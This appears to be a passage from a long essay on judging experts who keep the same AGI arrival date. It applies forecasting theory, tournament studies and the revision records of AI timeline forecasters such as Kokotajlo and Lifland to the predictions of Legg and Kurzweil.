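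Lewis's example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. If that is right, the next piece of news will probably favour Macron too, and might raise the figure to 63%. Bad news would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. The average forecast after the news stays at 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecaster should expect to raise the figure two times out of three. The forecaster's record would therefore often show a steady climb, even if the forecaster made no mistakes.

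Forecasts with a deadline move unevenly. If a head of state could die on any day, the chance of a death before December falls slightly with each uneventful day and jumps to 100% if the death occurs. Forecasters who anticipate the decline by dropping straight to zero become overconfident. "AGI by 2028" is the same kind of question, so its probability should normally fall gradually while AGI has not arrived. A sound forecast would stay at 50% only if a run of encouraging news offset that decline.

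This makes it harder to criticise forecasters who did revise their predictions, because someone whose probability of AGI by a fixed year has fallen a little every year may have reasoned well. Lewis thinks sluggish updating exists, but that an observer can establish it only from a long record, by checking whether events happen more often than the forecaster's later, supposedly better-informed probabilities imply.

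Lewis also gives a reason to be cautious when other people move towards an expert's date, as many have moved towards Kurzweil's. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and a worse forecaster gives each one 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd drifts towards the worse forecaster, who looks impressively early each time. The tenth doesn't happen, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, where lower is better. From a single question, nobody could tell this forecaster from a real expert.

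### Belief movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule about averages into an equation for how much a probability should move. It measures belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

Take a single step from p to q. The movement is (q − p)², and the uncertainty falls by p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtract the fall from the movement, and most of the terms cancel:

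(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and q on average equals p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The same is true of every later step. Adding the steps gives the theorem that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so a forecaster who starts at p should expect p(1 − p) of movement in total.

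Two tosses of a fair coin show it working. An observer wants to know whether both will land heads, and starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads, step by step | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. The movement in each row differs from 3/16. The theorem is about the average over all possible results, and an observer sees only one of them.

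Suppose a forecaster has given "AGI by 2028" a probability of exactly 50% from 2011 to 2026. The movement is zero. The uncertainty was 0.25 at the start and is still 0.25, so the fall in uncertainty is also zero, and the two sides balance. This forecaster does not claim to have learned anything about the answer in fifteen years, which may be disappointing but is not incoherent. The theorem would count against a forecaster who repeatedly grew very confident with hardly any movement along the way.

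The whole 0.25 of expected squared movement remains, with about two years left. A jump from 50% to 0% or 100% would use all of it at once. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, which is about the probability of an AI catastrophe, Thomas Kwa pointed out that a forecaster who moved only one percentage point at a time would need about 2,500 steps to get from 50% to certainty. Spread evenly over the weeks until the end of 2028, 0.25 amounts to a typical change of about five points a week.

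A commenter named Lawrence objected that the evidence need not arrive evenly. If only the event itself is informative, the probability falls by a fraction of a point each week until it either jumps to 100% or reaches zero. Kwa agreed that such cases exist, but both thought them rare for people who follow the subject closely. On Lawrence's model, a forecaster at 50% today should be at about 33% after one more year without AGI, so the number should soon start to change on either model. If Legg still says 50% at the end of 2027, he will have needed evidence from that year alone with a likelihood ratio of about 2, a much faster rate than he has needed since 2023.

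### What the theorem cannot show

One stream of very small movements cannot show that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin demonstrate this with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. A well-informed observer starts at 50%, sees no gaffe, and climbs to 100% in tiny steps. Fifty one-point steps, squared and summed, give only 0.005 of movement, a fiftieth of the expected amount, even though the observer updated correctly and had a 50% chance of seeing this path. The expected amount is higher because it is an average that includes the paths where the politician makes a gaffe and the probability drops sharply.

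Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, and the true threshold is probably nearer 1.3. A single question can therefore show that a forecaster moves too much, but showing that one moves too little takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Under Augenblick and Rabin's worst-case formula, even a forecaster who never moved at all couldn't be faulted until there were more than 100 such forecasts starting at 50%. Their more practical test needs about a dozen, but Legg has made only one, and its outcome isn't known yet.

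A series of expected values cannot be tested without its variance. A fifty-point swing in a probability is large because probabilities run from 0% to 100%, but an average date has no fixed scale to judge a change against. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of averages, however jumpy or flat, could be the likely result of some process if the possible outcomes are spread out in the right way. Legg's mean was 2028 in both 2009 and 2011, so by itself the lack of change is not evidence either way.

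Readers can calculate how far a predicted date should have moved only if the forecaster published a range along with the date, because the calculation uses the variance. The expected sum of squared changes in the mean date equals the expected fall in variance. The curve in Legg's blog post has a variance of about 38 squared years, or a standard deviation of just over six years. Between 2011 and the day AGI arrives, the expected movement in his mean date is therefore equivalent to one six-year shift, or four shifts of about three years.

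The range is also worth following because it can show learning when the central date doesn't move. *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) starts from the prediction that people who learn in a Bayesian way should state less uncertainty as the event approaches. If Legg's range had narrowed around 2028 while its centre stayed the same, that would be a sign of such learning.

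Augenblick and Rabin note that their test never catches an error made from exactly 50%. The right-hand side of the one-step equation contains (2p − 1), which is zero only when p is 50%, so from there the equation balances whatever the forecaster does next. This applies to Legg, who quotes the year for his 50% chance. The test also passes people who ignore evidence, because someone who misses a piece of news has the same beliefs as a rational person who never received it, and the equation still holds on average. An expert who stopped reading about AI in 2011 and one who has weighed every development since could both show fifteen years at 50%, and both would pass. A repeated date alone therefore cannot show that a forecaster has reasoned badly.

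### Nordhaus's test of successive forecasts

Economists have an older test for people who forecast the same event several times. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that if each forecast uses all the information available, its revisions should be unrelated to earlier revisions. The test is a regression:

this revision = a + b × previous revision + error

An efficient forecaster's successive revisions are uncorrelated. A positive correlation means that an upward revision tends to follow another upward revision, as happens when someone takes in news a bit at a time. Nordhaus ran 51 tests for this correlation on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and it was positive in 50.

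*Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) explains why past revisions to an efficient forecast should not predict the next one. The last revision brings a forecast to the true value, so the error in today's forecast equals the sum of all the revisions still to come. If past revisions could predict the next one, they could predict part of today's error, and the forecaster should already have removed that part. Efficient forecasts therefore approach the outcome along a "spiky" path and inefficient ones along a smooth path.

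This is compatible with Lewis's defence of smooth paths, because the two average over different things. Across many elections, or many deadlines, the rare large jumps cancel the runs of small steps, and the correlation is zero. Within one question on which the jump never came, only the small steps appear, all in the same direction. Nordhaus's test is therefore most useful on a collection of forecasts. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommends pooling several events when there are only a few forecasts of each. A run of revisions in one direction on a single AGI forecast is weak evidence of anything.

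Even with plenty of data, b can be hard to interpret. In *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011) collected estimates of b from later studies and found averages ranging from about −0.41 for British economic growth to about 0.40 for American corn harvests. They showed that several different mixtures of statistical modelling and intuition could produce the same value, so we can't tell from b alone how a forecaster combined the two.

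A forecaster who never revises passes Nordhaus's test trivially. Every revision is zero, so there is no correlation between earlier and later revisions to find, and b is strictly undefined because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Waiting to see whether the date proves wrong doesn't help either, since Bakhshi and colleagues point out that forecasts of one event can all miss on the same side because of a single late shock. The fund managers in their study overestimated British inflation in nearly every year, and they needed forecasts for seven separate years to call that a bias.

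## Comparing the expert with forecasters who did revise

To justify still giving 50% to 2028, Legg needs evidence since October 2023 with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The passage of time alone doesn't show whether developments in AI provided evidence that strong. Other forecasters watched the same field over the same years, and many published their dates more than once. The size of their revisions is a rough measure of how strong the evidence seemed to them.

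The number of forecasters who revised in the same direction is easy to misread. Suppose five forecasters each find independent evidence that doubles the odds of AGI by 2028. Together, these findings multiply the odds by 32. If instead one forecaster finds the evidence and the other four read about it in that person's blog post, the odds only double, although an observer still sees five people revise in the same direction. The observer also has to check that the same people gave both the earlier and the later forecasts.

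### How far the groups moved

| Group | Target | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | AGI under four conditions, including robotic skills | About 2070 (in 2020), 2031 (early 2025), 2033 (February 2026) |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2058 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |
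| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |

The Metaculus figures come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's definition of AGI as too strict because it requires general robotic skills, and too lenient because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. Legg's minimal AGI does not require robotic skills, so differing definitions may explain part of the five-year gap between 2033 and 2028. The February figure also predates most of the revisions that individual forecasters made in 2026.

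For years, the researcher surveys made forecasts look more stable than they were. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, in which newly contacted researchers gave 2060, almost the same as the 2016 result. But when the same team went back to people who had answered in 2016, those respondents' date had moved from 2062 to 2076, 14 years further from the dates given by Kurzweil and Legg.

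Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which 80,000 Hours reads as a sign that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as everyone else. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the December 2024 survey, with more than 1,000 respondents, gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. But the 2054 date is for one task, so it can't be added to the series of forecasts for human-level AI.

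The wording of a survey question can change a forecast more than several years of news. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task, while others estimated when labour would be fully automated. The 50% year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. Legg's date is 19 years earlier than the first and 88 years earlier than the second. The headline year also depends on the analyst. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to decide how to fit a curve to each response and how to combine the curves.

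The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. In that report, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines it as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. Both definitions are much harder to meet than minimal AGI.

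LEAP's 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year if that happens. Multiplying the two answers roughly implies a 20% chance by about 2039 and an overall median around 2057. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with Legg's unconditional 2028 therefore understates the gap in dates and ignores a large difference in what is being forecast.

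The AGI question shows what LEAP's forecasters predicted but not how their forecasts changed. LEAP also repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

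The 74% of panelists whose answers moved by one point or less over nine months may include people who changed their minds a good deal, because one point is the distance from credit cards to electricity. A panelist could also move their AGI forecast from 2038 to 2030 and give nearly the same answer, because AI would be a major technology by 2040 on either date. The remaining quarter is more informative, since about 40 people moved up and about 29 moved down by more than one point after the same nine months of news.

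### Individuals who moved back and forth

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, have one of the fullest records of revising their forecasts. They define AGI as top-expert-dominating AI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The later figures, for April, apply the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

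| Date of statement | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They all expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

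These records need the same checks as Legg's. Kokotajlo's 2070 figure is a later reconstruction from a 30% chance by 2040 he once entered on Metaculus. His median seems to fall from 2050 to 2030 within 2020, but the 2030 figure was for a "point of no return", which need not be the same event as AGI. The assumptions behind the forecasts changed too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Until then its forecasters had been unclear about this, and some had been assuming the opposite. A forecaster who stops allowing for government delays will give an earlier date even without learning anything new about AI.

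Newspapers are a poor source for these dates, and the forecasters' latest post is safer. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old modal year with a new median, or with the output of a model that used Lifland's settings rather than Kokotajlo's.

Many other forecasters followed the same pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts, with ranges, of roughly when machines will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, nearly everyone who updated moved later, including Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford; only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who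 updated moved earlier.

That unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only forecasters who updated. It leaves out anyone who looked at the evidence in March 2026 and saw no reason to change their forecast, and those are the people whose judgment would best support an expert who hasn't revised. LEAP's panel is a fairer comparison in this respect because it includes people who kept their forecasts. FutureSearch also notes that most famous people in AI give no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. Legg and Kurzweil are therefore less unusual among prominent figures than they seem when compared with forecasters who revise often.

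### The evidence behind the 2026 revisions

Much of the evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's results for new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, from three years of work to one.

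Modest changes like these move a date a long way. In April 2026 the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Three working years, or about 6,000 hours, is twelve doublings away, which at 5.5 months each takes until late 2031. One working year is a little over ten doublings away, and at 4 months each takes until autumn 2029. So the date moves by two years, with about three quarters of the change due to the doubling time. (The authors' own dates are earlier, partly because their model lets progress speed up as AI takes over research.)

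Other findings also suggested rapid progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at about 20 times METR's figure, whereas its author had expected about 4 times. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding in one survey and 4 times as fast in another seven months later, though the Project suspected that they were overestimating.

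The largest shift followed a METR report in November 2026 about progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was advancing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

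None of this directly gives a likelihood ratio for Legg's date. A ratio can be calculated from a revision only if the forecaster gave a probability for the same deadline before and after. Lifland did this once. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and in July 2022 he raised this to about 20% because he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. His odds went from about 1 to 9 to about 1 to 4, a ratio of at most 2.25. If a careful forecaster updated that much on a year of test results, a ratio of 2.7 over the three years since 2023 isn't excessive.

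### What the revisions imply about Legg and Kurzweil

The direction of the revisions favours Legg and Kurzweil, because the other forecasters have moved towards their dates. Metaculus's forecast was initially some forty years later than either of theirs and has since closed most of the gap. Lifland's was initially about thirty years later, and the AI Futures authors may now expect minimal AGI sooner than Legg does. They put the chance of an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%. Such an AI would also qualify as minimal AGI, so they must give minimal AGI at least that chance, and Legg allows until the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel, who questioned Legg in 2023 about his date, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

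Kokotajlo's record is the most relevant to whether a constant date can be reasonable. His median was 2027 in January 2024 and the end of 2030 two years later. He has usually been the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, so the November range suggests that his median is now back in 2027 or close to it. Someone who saw only the first and last of these dates would think he had never revised. In his judgement, then, the evidence since 2023 was about strong enough to justify keeping an early date, which has to be true for Legg's unchanged date to be reasonable. But Kokotajlo also thought that the evidence from 2025 called for a later date. Legg repeated his 50% by 2028 in December 2025, when most of the forecasters in FutureSearch's chart had just moved later. He did better than they did if he had considered the slowdown and judged it temporary, but he was just lucky if he hadn't noticed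 it.

The revisers' swings were partly noise. Lifland attributes most of his four-year move during 2025 to corrections to the group's own model and to early results from its replacement. He writes of the move from 2050 to 2038, "I forget exactly why I updated". A commenter on the April 2026 post by Kokotajlo and colleagues described where their own medians stood, reconsidered, and admitted that the views "aren't that stable". Some of the movement can be explained by reasonable uncertainty about the growth rate. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends. The predicted date depends so heavily on the growth rate that a few months of data can reasonably move it by years. Even so, an expert who ignored every swing of less than about three years would have lost little.

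The revisers also didn't reach their dates independently. Lifland moved his date to 2035 in mid-2024, partly, he said, because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. In August 2026 Kokotajlo had survey data implying that the coding speed-up from AI doubled every 3.6 months, but he used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. FutureSearch's author treats other people's revisions as a reason to revise. In November many people changed their dates because of one report about one company, so if METR's estimate is too high, they are all wrong for the same reason.

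Mowshowitz thought the November revisions went in the right direction but came months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If he is right about the delay, the revisers were slow to take in public information, a fault Nordhaus found in economic forecasters. An expert who had believed the companies and left their own forecast unchanged would have been ahead of the revisers.

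Agreement can also mislead people about how much they know. In August 2026 AI Futures forecasters extrapolated the arrival of automated coding from task lengths, coding speed-up and company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. Within three months METR's report had surprised all the forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland also still disagree with each other. When a commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that their dates had not drawn closer, Lifland conceded that this was "somewhat concerning". They work together and share evidence, yet their dates differ by about as many years as in early 2025, so the disagreement must come from assumptions that the evidence hasn't yet tested.

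Wider panels have a different weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that no expert has a track record on AGI. So neither a later date from LEAP nor an earlier one from the AI Futures Project settles whether Legg is right.

Sceptics who haven't revised their predictions fare worse in this comparison, though how much worse depends on what they ruled out. If Marcus is still as confident as he was in 2024 that AGI won't arrive by 2029, he should explain why the software results of 2026 changed so many other forecasters' predictions but not his. Brooks has an easier answer, because those results concern coding and research and are weak evidence about when a robot will behave like a dog.

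## Finding out why the estimate did not move

Legg, Kurzweil, Brooks and Marcus kept their predictions while many other forecasters revised theirs. This counts against them only if forecasters who revise tend to be more accurate. Psychologists have tested that on questions whose answers we now know, and their results give an observer a starting point before examining an expert's reasons.

### Revision habits as evidence of skill

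*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a change of leader in Zimbabwe. They could enter a new probability at any time until a question closed, or re-enter the old one to confirm it. The main analysis covers 515 forecasters and 481 questions, and the median question stayed open for 81 days.

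The researchers measured three habits on half of each person's questions and used them to predict the person's accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), on which a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5. The table gives the predicted score for someone one standard deviation below or above average on each habit.

| Habit | Below average | Predicted score | Above average | Predicted score |
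|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the last number | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Forecasters who seldom changed their number did clearly worse than those who often did. How often they re-entered the same number mattered much less. It made about as much difference as the one-hour training course that some forecasters took, which improved the predicted score from 0.36 to 0.34.

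Even that small gap appears only among people who revise equally often and by similar amounts. On its own, the share of repeated entries had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). People who often confirmed an old number also tended to enter more new ones, presumably because they looked at the question more often. So an expert repeating a date is almost no evidence of their skill either way. It is more informative to learn that they have never given any other date, which counts against them.

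Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else but had the most accurate final forecasts. Forecasters who made small changes, however, were already more accurate with their first forecast, so they had less to correct. An expert whose date has barely moved could therefore have been nearly right from the start.

Forecasters don't become more accurate by deliberately holding back their revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with every change shrunk by up to 30%, accuracy fell. The best forecasters made small changes because they correctly judged that they didn't need large ones. An expert who refuses on principle to revise an estimate isn't exercising that judgment.

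### Applying the results to a question that lasts decades

We can't learn much from the tournament about people who never revise, because the main analysis included only forecasters who had changed their number on at least ten questions. When the researchers lowered that minimum to two, repetition no longer predicted accuracy at a statistically significant level. They also measured each habit as an average over many questions, 113 for the typical participant. Even an excellent forecaster will have some questions on which nothing happens to justify a change, and we have only one question on which to judge Legg or Kurzweil.

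The benefit of updating also depends on the kind of question. In 73% of the tournament's questions where the researchers could define a status quo, timing affected the answer and the event did not happen. Forecasters can improve their scores on such questions simply by lowering their probabilities as the deadline approaches. Among the other questions, frequent updaters still did better, but the advantage of small changes was no longer statistically significant. Legg's forecast will belong with the 73% if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2028, and lowering his probability would then have improved his score, whereas it would have hurt his score if AGI does arrive.

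It is also unclear how often someone should revise a 19-year forecast like Legg's, which runs from 2009 to 2028. The typical tournament participant changed their number about once per question, in under three months. One year of Legg's forecast is proportional to about four days of an 81-day question, so by that measure a yearly review would be very frequent. But far more can happen in a year than in four days, and an expert who makes no change in fifteen years has ignored, or had an answer for, much more news than a volunteer who makes none in 81 days.

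Atanasov and colleagues expected revision habits to be useful where nobody can check accuracy for a long time. Their example is traditional dietary advice that has stayed the same for hundreds of years. People must have learned something about food in that time, so the lack of revision raises doubts about the advice. They add that modern nutritional science has had the opposite problem, and that its large swings on fat and sugar may reflect a shortage of reliable evidence. AI forecasters whose medians moved three years later and then back again could also be short of reliable evidence.

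An observer should take all this as mild evidence against an expert who never revises. It is too weak to settle whether the expert is credible, so that judgment should depend mainly on the expert's reasons.

### Good reasons for keeping a date

An expert can follow the evidence closely and still be right to leave a date alone. They may have expected the new evidence, evidence for an earlier date may have offset evidence for a later one, or the estimate may be too coarse to show a small change.

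An estimate can stay the same because pieces of evidence cancel out. If a breakthrough doubles the odds of AGI by 2028 and a disappointment halves them, the odds end up where they started. The odds also fall as time passes without AGI, so an expert with an early date always needs some encouraging news to offset this. Kokotajlo's date moved later and then back again. Legg's could have done the same between 2011 and 2023, when he made no known statement, so cancellation is a reasonable explanation in his case.

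Balanced evidence is a poorer explanation for a date that someone reviews every year. If the news has a 60% chance of leaving the date unchanged in any one year, the chance of ten such years in a row is only 0.6%. The tournament data also suggest that most repeated numbers did not come from carefully weighing evidence that happened to balance. If they had, people who made small changes should also have repeated their numbers more often, since no change is the smallest possible change, but the correlation between the two was 0.02.

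People evidently think in round numbers. In the tournament, the most common outcome was no change, followed by revisions of ten and five percentage points. If Legg rounds to the nearest ten, his "50%" could be 45%. The December 2011 curve, updated only for the passage of time, gives 27%. To reach 45%, he would need other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, compared with 2.7 to reach 50%. Rounding therefore explains some of why his estimate did not move, but not most of it.

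Kurzweil's estimate is even coarser, because he gives a year with no probability. He could have gone from 95% confidence in 2029 to 60% and still named the same year. The unchanged date therefore doesn't show that he ignores evidence, but we also learn little about his current beliefs when he repeats it.

### Whether the growth of computing power predicted the news

Kurzweil and Legg can both argue that their models predicted what happened. Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computation, and Legg did something similar. Al Fin reported in 2009 that Legg began his argument by predicting that computers capable of 10^18 calculations a second would be commonplace by 2020. Legg also explained why speed should matter. A faster computer can search through more programs for an intelligent one, and more programs would be suitable because they could be less efficient.

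The argument has two steps. Computing power has to grow as predicted, and that growth has to produce general intelligence by the predicted date.

The prediction about hardware was roughly right, if a little early. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer passed 10^18 calculations a second in 2020, using the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks. Frontier, in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass that speed on the standard ranking, which requires more precise arithmetic, in 2022, when such machines were still uncommon.

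But many people who thought 2029 was far too early also expected computers to keep getting faster. Suppose this much growth was 90% likely if AGI was on course for 2029 and 75% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the growth is weak evidence for the date. The growth doesn't establish the second step either. Computing power and the number of AI researchers grew over the same years, so it's hard to tell from the trend alone how much progress each caused. One way to separate their effects is to run old programs on new computers, as people have done with chess.

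A successful prediction also can't explain why Legg still says 50%. The years without AGI would by themselves have lowered his estimate to 27%, and returning to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. News that he fully expected can't supply that. Suppose he had been 95% sure in advance that AI would be about as capable as it is today. Then today's AI must have been likely on almost any AGI arrival date he considered possible. The ratio could be at most about 1.1, and that limit would be lower still if he had been more confident.

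Legg's unchanged estimate therefore makes sense only if something surprised him and pointed towards an earlier date. One possibility is the amount companies have spent on chips. They have bought so many that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown much faster than the chips have improved, and someone who extrapolated hardware alone in 2009 would have missed this. Another surprise probably pointed towards a later date. Legg told Shulman that theoretical neuroscience partly informed his estimate, and today's language models seem to have come much less from that field than from computing power.

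Kurzweil is in a better position, provided he always expected AGI to arrive near the end of his thirty years, because news that matched his expectations is then a good enough reason to keep 2029.

### Bad reasons for keeping a date

People tend to revise their estimates too little in response to evidence, which the psychologist Ward Edwards called conservatism. He described a typical experiment in 1968. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it's the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The correct probability is therefore 97%, but most people say between 70% and 80%.

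The error depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people single pieces of evidence of sixteen different strengths. People made too little of strong evidence and too much of weak evidence, and they treated the very weakest as if it were twice as strong as it was. The researchers fitted a simple curve to the answers:

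perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. People treat evidence with a ratio of 10 as if the ratio were about 5, evidence with a ratio of 2.7 as if it were 2.4, and evidence with a ratio of 1.1 as if it were nearly 1.2. They underreact when the ratio is above about 1.8 and overreact when it is below that.

The same pattern appeared when real money was at stake. In sports betting and in options on the American stock market, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news said little about it, and too little near the end. If AI forecasters behave similarly, their usual mistake in the 2010s would have been to change their dates too often. An expert who held steady through those years avoided it, whether through discipline or inattention. Under-reaction is a more serious worry now that 2028 and 2029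 are close and the evidence is stronger. (The options concerned prices months ahead at most, so applying the result to decades is a guess.)

Conservatism can't fully explain an unrevised date, because conservative people revise too little but in the right direction, so their dates should move slowly. A date that has not moved at all needs a further explanation, such as rounding or a stronger bias. Conservatism also did little harm in the tournament, where making everyone's changes 20–30% larger would have improved the final forecasts by only 0.3%.

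Belief perseverance is a stronger bias. People interpret new facts through their early theory of how something works, so they keep their first estimate even when the evidence shows it was wrong. Someone who believes that progress is exponential can read a rapid advance as confirmation and a slow year as the flat part of the curve. Someone who believes that language models only imitate understanding can dismiss each new ability as better imitation. Both may follow the news every day, so being well informed doesn't show that a person is open to changing their estimate.

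An expert may also keep a predicted date because changing it would look bad. In 1996 the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole published a model of managers who want to seem quick to learn. Early in their careers, these managers overreact to new information. Later they underreact, because changing course would suggest that their earlier decisions were mistaken. In later experiments, the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann found that people value consistency in others and stay consistent to signal their own ability.

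Audiences have reason to trust consistency, because the tournament forecasters who changed their numbers least were more accurate from the start. Forecasters can therefore gain credibility by faking consistency. Kurzweil has an obvious incentive to keep his prediction, since people know him partly for the year 2029. Forecasters who publish an update every few months have the opposite incentive, because an update with no change attracts little interest. We can seldom see a person's motive, but we can check whether they have publicly changed their mind about anything else that mattered to them.

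Some experts admit that a prediction failed but don't let the failure affect the rest of their forecast. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two common defences: experts claim that the predicted event almost happened (the "close-call" defence) or that it will happen eventually (the "off-on-timing" defence). Experts who strongly preferred definite answers were especially reluctant to acknowledge mistakes and likely to exaggerate how well they did on long-range forecasts in their own field.

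"I was only off on the timing" is a poor defence of a timeline prediction, because timing is all the prediction is about. If AGI arrives in 2031, Kurzweil will have been wrong about 2029, even if a two-year error may seem small after thirty years. Legg would not need the excuse, because his distribution gave 2031 a reasonable chance. Sceptics can use it too. A critic who said in 2022 that language models were about to stop improving can say every year that the halt is still coming. The excuse is sometimes true, but an expert who uses it after every miss and never changes the main date is no longer learning from the errors.

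### Why argument seldom changes a forecast

Critics have put their case to Legg and Kurzweil for years, but neither has changed his dates. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the evidence suggests that well-informed people don't usually change their minds when they hear good arguments.

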